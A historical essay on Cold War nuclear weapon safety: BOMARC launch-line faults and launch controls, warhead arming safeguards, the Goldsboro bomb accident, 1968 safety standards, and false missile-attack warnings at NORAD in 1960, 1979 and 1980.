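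The second defect was in the telephone lines that carried the launch commands. Each site had two lines on different routes, so that one explosion or fault was unlikely to cut both. A device at the site monitored the main line and switched to the second if it failed. If both failed, the device stayed connected to the second line, and the amplifiers raised the faint noise on it until the receiver treated the noise as random bits. Earnest's team calculated that these bits would produce something resembling a "fire" command for one of the missiles in a little over two minutes on average.

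The designers had included the spare line to prevent a failure to fire, but had neglected what the equipment would do if both lines failed. Earnest wrote a report on the problem, "Inadvertent Erection of the IM-99A" (IM-99A was the Air Force's designation for the first model). By his account, both lines failed a couple of weeks later at a site in Maryland, near Washington. A missile erected and began its launch sequence, then aborted because the noise had not supplied the guidance commands. The Air Force put him in charge of a committee from MIT and the telephone company AT&T, which decided to have the receiver disconnected when both lines were bad.

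This made the link fail-safe, but it also meant that the missiles would stay in their shelters if bombs cut both lines, though random noise could not have aimed them at a bomber anyway.

### How long noise takes to produce a command

Earnest does not give the length of the command, and in 1998 he could not recall the data rate of the lines. Accounts of SAGE often give the rate as 1,300 bits a second. The illustrative calculation below assumes that rate and does not reconstruct the real message.

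A given n-bit pattern has a 1/2ⁿ chance of starting at any point in a random stream, so it appears about once every 2ⁿ bits. At 1,300 bits per second, the line delivers 156,000 bits in two minutes. A 17-bit pattern appears about once every 131,072 bits, or 101 seconds, and an 18-bit pattern about once every 262,144 bits, or 202 seconds. A wait of a little over two minutes therefore implies a command of roughly 17 bits.

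The exact wait also depends on the pattern. It takes four coin tosses on average to get a head followed by a tail, but six to get two heads in a row. After the first head, someone waiting for a tail who tosses another head can still complete the pattern on the next toss, while someone waiting for a second head who tosses a tail has to start again. Earnest's team used a Markov analysis, which can account for this by tracking how much of the pattern the stream has matched so far. In the extreme case, a command of 17 ones would take about 202 seconds to appear, twice the simple estimate.

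The real command may have been longer, because the noise could match the command for any one of several missiles. Ray describes clusters of 28 shelters. If each of 28 missiles had its own 22-bit command, noise would produce one of them about every 150,000 bits (2²² ÷ 28), which would again take close to two minutes.

With an average wait of two minutes for a false command, the chance of at least one within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/2). That is about 22% in the first half-minute and more than 99% in ten minutes. Almost any serious failure of both lines would therefore have raised a missile.

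Ten extra bits would multiply the average wait for a false command by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, from two minutes to about 34 hours. Twenty extra bits would raise it to about four years. At 1,300 bits a second, ten bits take less than a hundredth of a second to send, but they would make a genuine command slightly more likely to arrive damaged. If noise on a working line corrupts one bit in a thousand, a 17-bit command arrives intact 98.3% of the time and a 27-bit command 97.3% of the time. Failures to fire would increase slightly while false commands became much rarer, and the sender can repeat a command that fails.

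The guidance commands protected against an accidental launch in the same way, provided they were long enough. Suppose noise produced a false fire command every two minutes on average, and the missile also needed three guidance messages within 30 seconds, each as likely to appear in noise as the fire command. Each message would have a 22% chance of appearing in time, and all three together about 1%, so noise would cause a launch in about three hours on average. If each guidance message had ten more bits, the chance of all three appearing would fall to about one in 70 billion. Only bits that must have a particular value add protection, so the part of a message that gives a heading helps little, because the missile would presumably accept almost any heading.

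Earnest's team concluded that a complete set of acceptable commands was extremely improbable. Their conclusion is believable, but it depends on message lengths that Earnest does not report.

### Checking the story against the official history

Ray's history confirms that BOMARCs sometimes erected without orders. On 1 May, 24 May, 30 July and 30 September 1960, shelter roofs opened and A models with nuclear warheads rose inside. In most of these cases, corroded plugs and jacks had caused a short circuit. Seeping water caused another missile to rise in July 1961 at Suffolk County, New York. In January 1962, a circuit fault raised a B model during a check at Langley, Virginia. The missile knocked over a radiation screen as it rose to an angle of 60 to 70 degrees.

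None of these entries mentions telephone lines. The location is also a serious problem for Earnest's account, because Ray names all eight American sites and none was in Maryland. The nearest to Washington was Langley, more than 100 miles away. It became operational only in October 1960, after that year's four erections. The phrase "most cases" allows for a different cause in at least one of the four, but Ray does not state where they happened.

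According to Ray, launching an A model from ready storage took deliberate action both at the site and at the direction centre. If someone at the site had to act before a missile would erect, noise alone could not have raised it. But that requirement may have applied only to launch, or may have begun after Earnest's study.

Earnest gave the 1998 lecture, which moves the incident to "suburban Washington", and forwarded the posts reprinted in *Stories about SAGE*, so neither is independent evidence. His explanation of the fault is detailed and technically plausible, and his general claim that missiles rose unexpectedly agrees with the official record. But the only evidence for the Maryland incident is his memory, and he has at least the location wrong if it was an operational site.

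The erections that Ray records also show the limits of protection by a longer command. A corroded plug could raise a missile without any command, because the short circuit had the same effect as one. Adding bits to the message could not guard against a fault downstream of the receiver that read it.

### Proving the missile safe

Earnest came across the telephone fault while seeking approval for nuclear warheads on the second-generation BOMARC. A government board required his team to prove that the probability of an equipment malfunction causing an accidental launch on any given day was below a very small number, which he does not give, and that one "berserk" person could not launch a missile alone.

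A daily limit can sound stricter than it is, because a one-in-a-million chance each day comes to about 0.4% over ten years. The calculation also includes only the faults the analysts have thought of. The one-person requirement is even harder to prove, because the team has to rule out every way someone with access could act, and component failure rates do not help with that.

Besides Earnest's calculations, approval involved rules for handling the warheads. Ray describes how an Air Force safety group drafted these rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense reviewed them, and the President signed them. The first BOMARC squadron became operational in September 1959, but the safety group objected that nothing would hold back a missile lying in its shelter if the booster ignited by accident. The Air Force therefore withheld permission to fit the warheads until April 1960. *Secrets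 of the BOMARC* (Maloney, 2014) gives the date as May. The warhead also had safety devices that kept it from arming until the missile had launched and travelled a certain distance.

In January 1962, an Air Force safety survey at Langley found that one disturbed or disloyal person who knew the system might be able to launch a B model alone. The person could do this from either the missile site or the direction centre, and one method involved tampering with computer tapes. Earnest's team had persuaded the board that a launch by one person was impossible, apparently for the same model. Ray does not mention their proof, so it is unclear whether they had overlooked the tapes or the equipment had changed since. They might easily have missed the tapes, because someone who alters the data on a tape can make the computer treat a false target as real without having to defeat the launch circuits.

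The Air Force responded by requiring two knowledgeable people to be present whenever anyone had access to the vulnerable equipment. It also introduced strict rules for inspecting, storing and controlling the program tapes. By the end of 1962, the safety group wanted the launch circuits changed so that authorised people at both places had to take a deliberate manual action. In July 1963, Air Defense Command adopted a blank telephone plug that interrupted the data connection at the site. The plug had a red streamer at least ten inches long to make it conspicuous. The duty officer removed the plug when the direction centre told him to.

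The plug would also have blocked the noise in Earnest's account, however long the command was, because no data could reach the missile while the plug was in place. But a missile that could launch in 30 seconds now had to wait for an officer to answer a call and remove the plug.

Ray notes that human error had traditionally caused more than half of accidents, but equipment failures caused 88 of the 133 BOMARC mishaps from 1960 to 1963, and personnel errors caused 45. The safety group therefore could not concentrate on people alone. Most of the mishaps were minor, and the count includes test missiles without warheads. The total fell from 54 in 1961 to 14 in 1963. One of the more alarming mishaps occurred at McGuire, New Jersey, in December 1962, when a small explosive charge accidentally fired in a B model fitted with its nuclear warhead, and a timer ran down to two seconds before zero. There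 was no nuclear explosion in the four years, which is reassuring about the warhead's own safety devices but much less so about the launch equipment.

### Agreement between Minuteman crews

Minuteman, the Air Force's intercontinental ballistic missile, entered service in 1962. BOMARC needed new guidance for each moving bomber, but Minuteman's targets were fixed and already set when a valid launch order arrived, so its crews only had to pass on the order. Minuteman therefore lacked the guidance check that had stopped the missile in Earnest's story.

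In his memoir *Doomsday Delayed*, Rubel, a Pentagon official at the time, recounts how civilian officials learned of the original launch arrangements. According to the publisher's description, the design invited an unauthorised or accidental launch of tens or even hundreds of missiles with little or no warning. This is another participant's later account, but documents from 1961 show that the subject reached the Secretary of Defense. Air Force Systems Command's *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016), a file of those documents, lists his memorandum to the Secretary of the Air Force on Minuteman "flexibility and safety", dated 14 July. A draft report from the same month had separate parts on flexibility and nuclear safety. Flexibility affects safety because, if missiles can launch only in large groups, one mistake launches the whole group.

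The National Park Service describes an underground launch centre where two officers verified a coded order and took two launch keys from a locked safe. Under Minuteman's published principle, a second crew in another launch centre must normally agree as well before the missiles launch. The two SAGE directors whom Earnest described worked in the same building. Officers in one room can persuade, threaten or mislead each other, and an equipment fault may affect them both. A crew some miles away is less exposed to these risks.

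The second crew gives little protection against a false order that appears genuine to everyone. If both crews receive the same message and verify it in the same way, their agreement shows only that the message passed the same check twice. Requiring both crews to agree can also cause a failure to fire, because an attack may destroy one centre and leave the other crew unable to launch. Designers can let the surviving crew act alone, but then they have to prevent anyone from using that exception in peacetime.

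A second crew also cannot detect an error in the software that carries its order. BOMARC's controls on program tapes helped ensure that nobody had altered them, but an authentic tape can still contain a mistake. For nuclear weapon systems such as Minuteman, the Air Force came to require a "nuclear safety cross-check analysis", in which an organisation independent of the developer examines critical software for errors and unauthorised instructions that could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. The BOMARC test defect is a good argument for such reviews, because engineers from outside Boeing found it by reading Boeing's design. But reviewers who check a program only against its specification will approve a faulty rule that is also in the specification.

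## Arming conditions inside nuclear weapons

A missile launched by mistake does not necessarily cause a nuclear explosion, because its warhead has its own arming conditions. Designers look for conditions that a deliberate attack produces but a fire, a crash or a technician's mistake does not. This is difficult because a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft is exposed to many of the same conditions as one dropped on a target.

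### Sensing a real flight

Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, notes that physicists at Los Alamos were already worrying in 1945 about bombs going off in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Early bombs had a simple safeguard: crews kept the fissile material in a separate capsule until they armed the weapon. In the late 1950s, sealed-pit weapons, which had the fissile material built in, began to replace these bombs. The new weapons were ready for immediate use, but nobody could confirm that they were safe by checking where a capsule was.

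*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is an engineer's account of safety, security and use control (S2C). In January 1958, Stevens briefed an Air Force safety group on a new missile warhead. He and his colleagues considered the warhead inert until it received two separate signals, which the missile would send only after launch. The group objected that someone who knew the design could supply the signals, and proposed to rely on guards. Stevens's supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, instead added a switch that responded to the motion of a real flight, and the Air Force had kits to fit it by August 1959.

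The switch was mainly meant to protect against honest mistakes by friendly troops. The director of another weapons laboratory had seen a technician testing a warhead's connector with a meter. A warhead in a workshop, or even one that falls off a trailer, does not undergo the long, steady acceleration of a rocket.

The designers first meant the switch to respond when the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. An Army project officer, Captain Samuel Skemp, objected that it might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment at the critical moment. The designers then turned the sensor round so that it responded to the launch instead. This removed one way for the weapon to fail near its target, but the launch met the condition several minutes earlier, when the missile might still malfunction. Stevens writes that the Army never accepted the need for the devices.

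### The crew's decision and the coded lock

A motion sensor cannot detect whether anyone meant to release the weapon, so designers also required a signal of human intent. On a bomber, this signal came from a control box in the aircraft. Carl Carlson, a Sandia physicist, found that two simple switching operations were enough to arm a bomb, and that a bomb that had armed itself could not always be made safe again. Sandia redesigned the box and proposed a second switch in the cockpit, which engineers called the "war-peace switch", so that another crew member had to confirm the decision. The services at first declined to pay for the new box, but according to Stevens, both devices arrived in American bombers in 1958 and 1959.

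Coded locks address a different danger, the unauthorised use of a working weapon. In late 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases where a few American guards had nominal possession of nuclear weapons assigned to allied forces. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, realised that an experimental Sandia safety switch could serve as a lock. The switch closed only when it received a certain series of pulses. Sandia called it a "prescribed action link", but the military services insisted on "permissive", which reflected a bitter argument over civilian control. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for US nuclear weapons supporting NATO.

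Commanders want a nuclear weapon's lock released as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, while safety engineers want its safety switch to prevent arming until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. Sandia therefore kept the two separate in the hardware and assigned them to different groups of engineers. If one device had done both jobs, crews who unlocked a bomb in a crisis would also have removed its protection in a runway crash.

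### Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed structurally. Five of the eight crew survived. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs separated from the aircraft at between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. Each bomb probably had a yield of two to four megatons, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear weapons policy.

Sandia engineers examined the remains and wrote a report the following month. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises it bomb by bomb. The break-up had started the fuzing sequence in both, by pulling out safety pins that normally came out only when a person intended it. The two bombs then behaved differently:

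| Condition | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins out and fuzing started | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute descent | Yes, and it landed nearly intact | No, it fell free and broke apart |
| Timer started the main power supply | Yes, by implication | No |
| Arming switch | Stayed at "safe" | Impact turned its indicator to "armed" but damaged its contacts |

The break-up thus met the first bomb's conditions for release and descent, but not the condition that the crew set it to "armed". The second bomb lacked power, and its switch could not have passed a current even with power. A part of the second bomb that contains uranium is still underground. The Air Force dug to 50 feet in waterlogged farmland without finding it, then bought an easement so that nobody could dig there without permission.

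Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe, according to a document obtained by the writer Eric Schlosser and quoted by the public radio station KVPR (2013). According to Arms Control Wonk, Jones judged that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense at the time of the accident, later attributed the outcome to luck, "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

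The 1961 report qualifies both statements. Jones's description fits the first bomb but not the second, which was not close to a nuclear explosion. McNamara's version is misleading even for the first, because it suggests that two loose wires failed to touch by chance, when in fact a switch stayed in its safe position as designed. But the switch was less reliable than this suggests. The National Security Archive notes that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and the second bomb showed that a blow could turn it towards "armed". Later official statements do not establish how close the first bomb came to a nuclear explosion. The joint account by the Departments of Defense and Energy, which Stevens reproduces, states only that no explosion occurred, and classification rules prevented him from adding to it.

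The three failures among four devices are perhaps more revealing than the surviving switch. If each device had an independent 1% chance of failing in a crash, at least three of the four would fail in only about four crashes in a million. A common-cause failure, brought on by the break-up, is far more likely. Some of the devices had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since the bomb had in fact left its aircraft and was falling. The designers had assumed that this would happen only when a crew dropped it, much as the mine designers assumed that only a ship would disturb the magnetic field.

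In February 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had proposed getting rid of the cords that pulled out the pins, for operational reasons rather than safety. When the aircraft crashed, kits for a modification that would have made the bombs respond better were already in the supply system. The Air Force withdrew bombs of this type from deployment until it had fitted the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such repairs reached the weapons promptly.

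### The 1968 targets

Before 1968 a typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation from component failure, without stating whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. An exception was the limit set by the board that reviewed BOMARC, which was per day. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Department of Defense to the weapons laboratories, recognized that if the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the chance that one would go off was about 1 in 100, which no politician could accept.

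Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 therefore specified the units. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning warhead components was not to exceed:

- 1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime, before launch, in normal storage and operation;
- 1 in 10⁶ per warhead exposure or accident, before launch, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash;
- 1 in 10⁴ between launch and the final arming signal.

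For 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions allows a combined risk of 10,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 100,000, over their lifetimes. The combined risk allowed for abnormal conditions depends on how many warheads are in accidents. For 50 warheads, it would be 50 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 20,000, which is five times the total for normal conditions. The letter sets separate limits for normal and abnormal conditions, and neither is annual, although the National Security Archive describes the standard as an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons.

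The two limits before launch also apply only when the warhead has received no input signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. They therefore do not cover the risk that a crew member arms a bomb by mistake or that a saboteur sends the right signal.

Walske added that he understood from informal discussions with the laboratories that the new standards would not increase development time or cost. This is surprising if the laboratories expected to have to prove they had met the standards.

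### Why tests cannot confirm the figures

To show with 95% confidence that the chance of detonation in an accident is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million accident tests without a detonation. Ten such tests would show only that the chance was below about 26%. To show that warheads met the lifetime limit, they would have to observe about three billion warhead lifetimes without a detonation.

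Engineers can get round this by using several independent barriers and testing each one separately. If a detonation requires three such barriers to fail, and each fails in no more than 1 in 100 accidents, the combined chance is at most one in a million. About 300 successful tests of each barrier, or 900 in all, would support the 1-in-100 figures. In October 1961 a joint report by the three weapons laboratories had recommended a similar approach, with several components between the energy source and the detonators, each responding to a different and independent condition. The laboratories also wanted failures to leave the weapon safe, and the National Security Archive quotes their view that equipment malfunctions were "never assumed to be negligible".

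Stevens came to distrust multiplying estimated probabilities together. He describes how the laboratories considered one requirement met because a detonation of the conventional explosive at the worst point was unlikely, say 1 in 1,000, and the chance that this would cause a nuclear yield was also about 1 in 1,000. The product is 1 in 1,000,000, but if each estimate is ten times too low, the true figure is 1 in 10,000. He was more scornful of contractors who claimed far smaller probabilities without any data to support them. He and a colleague at Livermore eventually agreed not to include probabilities in their safety analyses.

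Stevens's group then tried to list every way a system could fail. To keep the work unclassified, they drew the wiring of an imaginary electric stove with about as many switching functions as an early nuclear weapon, and called the project HOTPOINT. The computer found so many possible failure paths that nobody could have examined them all.

Fire tests between 1969 and 1972 also showed that the plastics insulating the circuits turned to char when heated, and char conducts electricity. A fire could therefore connect two circuits that were separate on the drawing, and a calculation based on the drawing would wrongly treat them as independent.

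### Strong links and weak links

By the middle of 1969 Stevens's group had a design that made most of this analysis unnecessary. It surrounds the parts essential for detonation with a barrier against stray electricity, called an exclusion region. The only ways through are switches called strong links, which are robust enough to stay open in a crash. One closes on a signal of human intent and the other on evidence of a real flight, and both must close before the weapon can detonate. The intent signal is a distinctive pattern, whereas older switches responded to an ordinary steady current, which a damaged aircraft could supply from many places.

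No barrier survives every fire, so the design also includes a weak link, a part that detonation requires and that heat destroys early. Fire is a common cause of failure that can damage every part of the weapon, so the designers intended the weak link to fail before the strong links or the barrier. If it does, electricity that gets in later cannot detonate the weapon.

Engineers now had to show only that one part would fail before another across the range of plausible fires, rather than predict everything a burning circuit might do. They could test this with real parts in a furnace. Stevens wanted to be able to put the hardware on a table, state how it would behave and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. The argument still depends on anticipating the right kinds of fire. For example, a fire that heats the weapon unevenly might reach a strong link first, and tests with even heating would not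 reveal that problem.

### The fear of failure to fire

Each of these conditions adds to the risk that a weapon will fail to fire. If three added devices each work 99.9% of the time, about three more weapons in a thousand will fail, and planners can allow for this by assigning more weapons. A design fault is much more serious because it may disable every weapon of that type.

A mechanical safety device had already failed in a Navy warhead. A physicist at the Livermore laboratory had designed it in a hurry, and Sandia engineers arranged its production. They tested it in ordinary air, but the sealed interior of the warhead contained no oxygen, which affected the sliding metal surfaces and made the device too stiff for its motor to turn. Routine checks of stockpiled weapons revealed the problem, and the laboratories had to carry out a costly refit. Stevens writes that the Navy did not soon forgive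 them. The failure gave officers a reason beyond prejudice to resist later devices.

General Power wrote in 1959 that an accidental detonation was "extremely remote" and asked that safety be balanced against reliability and quick reaction. Carlson accepted that year that a useful weapon could not be absolutely safe, and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages". But he gave more weight to the consequences of an accident, because a second weapon can make up for a dud, whereas an accidental nuclear explosion might lead the public to demand severe limits on the arsenal, or be mistaken for the start of a war.

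Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore branch, thought the laboratory gave safety too little weight relative to reliability. In "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", he pointed out that many more staff assessed reliability than safety. Managers recalled the paper and kept a single copy on file, but they did not entirely ignore his complaint. They included him in Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety, which they held in early 1968.

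The first bomb with the new devices, a version of the B61, was to be carried by ageing F-4 aircraft. These could not send the intent signal in flight, so Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as possible, when they entered the code to unlock the bomb. The Air Force instead decided to bypass the intent-signal device when the bomb was loaded, which left the bomb on peacetime alert with only one of its two safety features.

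### Older weapons on alert

The new design went into new weapons, but thousands of older ones remained in service. In February 1974 Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, asked Sandia's senior managers to support a programme to refit the older bombs. Two vice presidents opposed it. They argued that the programme would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research, but they did not raise failure to fire as an objection.

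In a letter to the government that November, Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon and replacing four others over the next ten years. Until then, he wanted aircraft to stand alert with these weapons only for missions that national security absolutely required. According to the National Security Archive, he and Peurifoy also showed officials circuit boards burned in nuclear weapon incidents, to illustrate the danger that a fire might arm a weapon. Don Cotter, by then a senior Pentagon official, reacted angrily, although he had promoted flight sensors at Sandia in the 1950s.

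The government responded with studies, one of which found that engineers could not calculate how likely the older weapons were to detonate in certain accidents, or even show how unsafe they were. Senior officials decided that more study and gradual improvement were enough, since no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred. That record was weak evidence of safety, because the country had had too few serious accidents to distinguish a risk of one in a million per accident from one in a hundred.

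Sandia later named four weapons that needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Department of Defense accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. A Sandia review published in 1987 still listed all four as a concern.

The longest dispute was over SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Its warhead was about two-thirds developed by early 1968, before the strong-link design existed. Sandia's president wrote to the Department of Energy about the missile in 1989 but received no answer. The question reached Congress in the spring of 1990, and in May the *Washington Post* reported that the missile was still on alert despite the laboratories' doubts. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it off the bombers in June, pending a safety study.

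The study's charter required numerical estimates of risk, and the analysts used the kind of fault-tree calculation that Stevens had distrusted for twenty years. In July they concluded that the missile was not safe enough, which matched an earlier minority opinion based on engineering judgement alone. Cheney made the ban on peacetime loading permanent in December 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter.

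## Attack warning as a condition for nuclear launch

The safety devices inside a warhead guard against accidents and tampering, but they would not stop a launch that a president ordered because he wrongly believed enemy missiles were coming. The order would be valid, the crews would intend to carry it out, and the missiles would actually fly, so the launch would satisfy every arming condition. Someone has to catch the error earlier, in the warning system.

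### From satellite to president

After a run of false alarms in 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a two-step process for detecting missiles. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and compared it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then picked up the missile in flight.

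Most of the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's analysis with the raw data.

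If the data were threatening or merely ambiguous, the posts conferred at up to three levels:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they were seeing until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect the bombers and command aircraft.
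- A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Nobody had ever called one.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, satellites could give perhaps 27 minutes' warning and the northern radars close to 15. A president who waited for the radars would have had less than 15 minutes for the conferences, his decision and the launch. The radars used in the 1960s to detect missiles from submarines near the coast gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

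At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, received a false attack warning by phone. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he wondered afterwards how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

The system had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so it also reacted to many other events. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. The conferences on possible threats totaled 147 in 18 months, or about two a week. Four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and two of these involved real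 objects, namely the rocket body and missiles from a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980. Odom (1980) told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the predicted impact area of one missile in the exercise included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### Launch on warning and the two-sensor rule

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. "Riding out" an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Some writers use "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning, while others reserve it for a launch that waits for stronger evidence, such as the first explosion.

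American procedures called for two kinds of sensor to agree before anyone treated an attack as confirmed, a principle known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so something that causes a false reading in one will seldom cause a false reading in the other. American mine designers had relied on the same idea when they combined magnetic and pressure detectors. But the rule delays confirmation, because officers have to wait for the slower sensor. It also protects only against errors in the sensors, because an error in a computer that handles data from both can look like agreement between them.

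Podvig (2006) compares flight times in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* and argues that the Soviet Union could not count on having time to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor. American submarines could fire from within about 15 minutes' flight of Moscow, and Russian satellites could not see launches from the Pacific. Russian radars also stood close to the targets they protected, so they detected missiles late. In most of the attacks that Podvig modelled, the United States would have confirmation from both kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might not detect the attack until 20 minutes before impact, and might not confirm it until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10.

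Podvig concludes that Moscow could not depend on launch on warning in peacetime. Soviet planners seem to have assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, which would give them time to disperse their forces and move their leaders into shelters. In 2006 he thought that Moscow probably could launch on warning in such a crisis.

Podvig later reported stronger evidence on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet weapons programmes since the 1960s, had written notes in a copy of Podvig's book. Khromov explained that the Soviet term often translated as "launch on warning" meant a launch after some warheads had landed and while others were still on their way. Leaders could use the warning time to prepare the forces, but they could give the launch order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This is one man's testimony, though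 Podvig never found a document that contradicted it. Waiting for explosions also put the leaders who had to give the order at risk, and Perimeter was meant to solve this problem.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it detected the moon and gave a false warning of a possible missile attack.

A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from 3,000 miles away, roughly the limit of Thule's range, takes about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By the time the moon's echo arrives, the radar may have sent dozens more pulses. If it matches the echo to the latest pulse, the moon appears to be a large object a few thousand miles away.

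Borning (1987) writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the system reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. The official history by Wainstein and colleagues gives a less dramatic account, in which the echoes appeared in one of the radar's beams, the computer predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering to exclude echoes from the moon.

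In either account, the radar hardware worked. Borning blames the specification, because nobody had considered the moon when deciding how the system should act. If the 99.9% figure is right, it can only have measured how well the signal matched the designers' idea of a missile, and could not have included the chance that they had left something out.

### The exercise tape, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and senior officers joined a threat assessment conference.

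The false missile warning came from a computer tape made for an exercise. According to UPI (2019), a lieutenant colonel who had been given access to the wrong machine accidentally loaded the tape into the live warning system. Borning says instead that the tape ran on a computer that someone had wrongly connected to that system. The alarm lasted six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits the radar sites with ending it by telling the warning centre that they could see no attack. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough to make officers sceptical from the start.

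A good exercise tape resembles a real attack in every detail, so a stricter rule for recognising attacks would not have rejected it. The BOMARC test switch had created the same danger twenty years earlier by leaving artificial launch commands in live missiles. The reliable remedy is to keep test data off live equipment. In September 1980 NORAD opened a separate test centre with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain.

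### The faulty chip, 1980

The false alarms of the following summer came from a single component. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, which was too brief for anyone to act. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the sequence on 3 June:

| Time after first display | Event |
|---|---|
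| 0 minutes | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200, and shortly afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

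Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. According to Department of Defense testimony, it took two to three minutes to recognise the error. Borning writes that the alert was cancelled after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, which fits when the error was recognised but not Brown's account of when the bomber crews could stand down.

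Forces continued to react after officers knew the warning was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everybody knew there was no threat. But under existing procedure, such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The aircraft left Hawaii even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* adds that the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position near Washington.

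Investigators traced the fault to an integrated circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's messages to the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent the posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. An error in one bit was enough to turn a 0 (0000 in binary) into a 2 (0010). NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed nothing unusual.

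NORAD then ran the live system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error, and added a program to catch it. On 6 June the error returned and caused another false alarm. The program did not catch it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

The repairs that followed dealt with the design as well as the chip:

- Line-test messages no longer contained a field for the number of missiles.
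- NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever it sent a real attack warning.
- Programs compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and new error-detecting codes could reveal damage in transmission.
- SAC's duty officer, who had previously had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

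Until then the duty officer had in effect been part of an automated trigger, because he had orders to apply a rule with one input and act on the result. The senators still defended his decision as prudent, because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape and starting their engines did not commit anyone to an attack. Unlike a missile, a bomber can be recalled even after takeoff.

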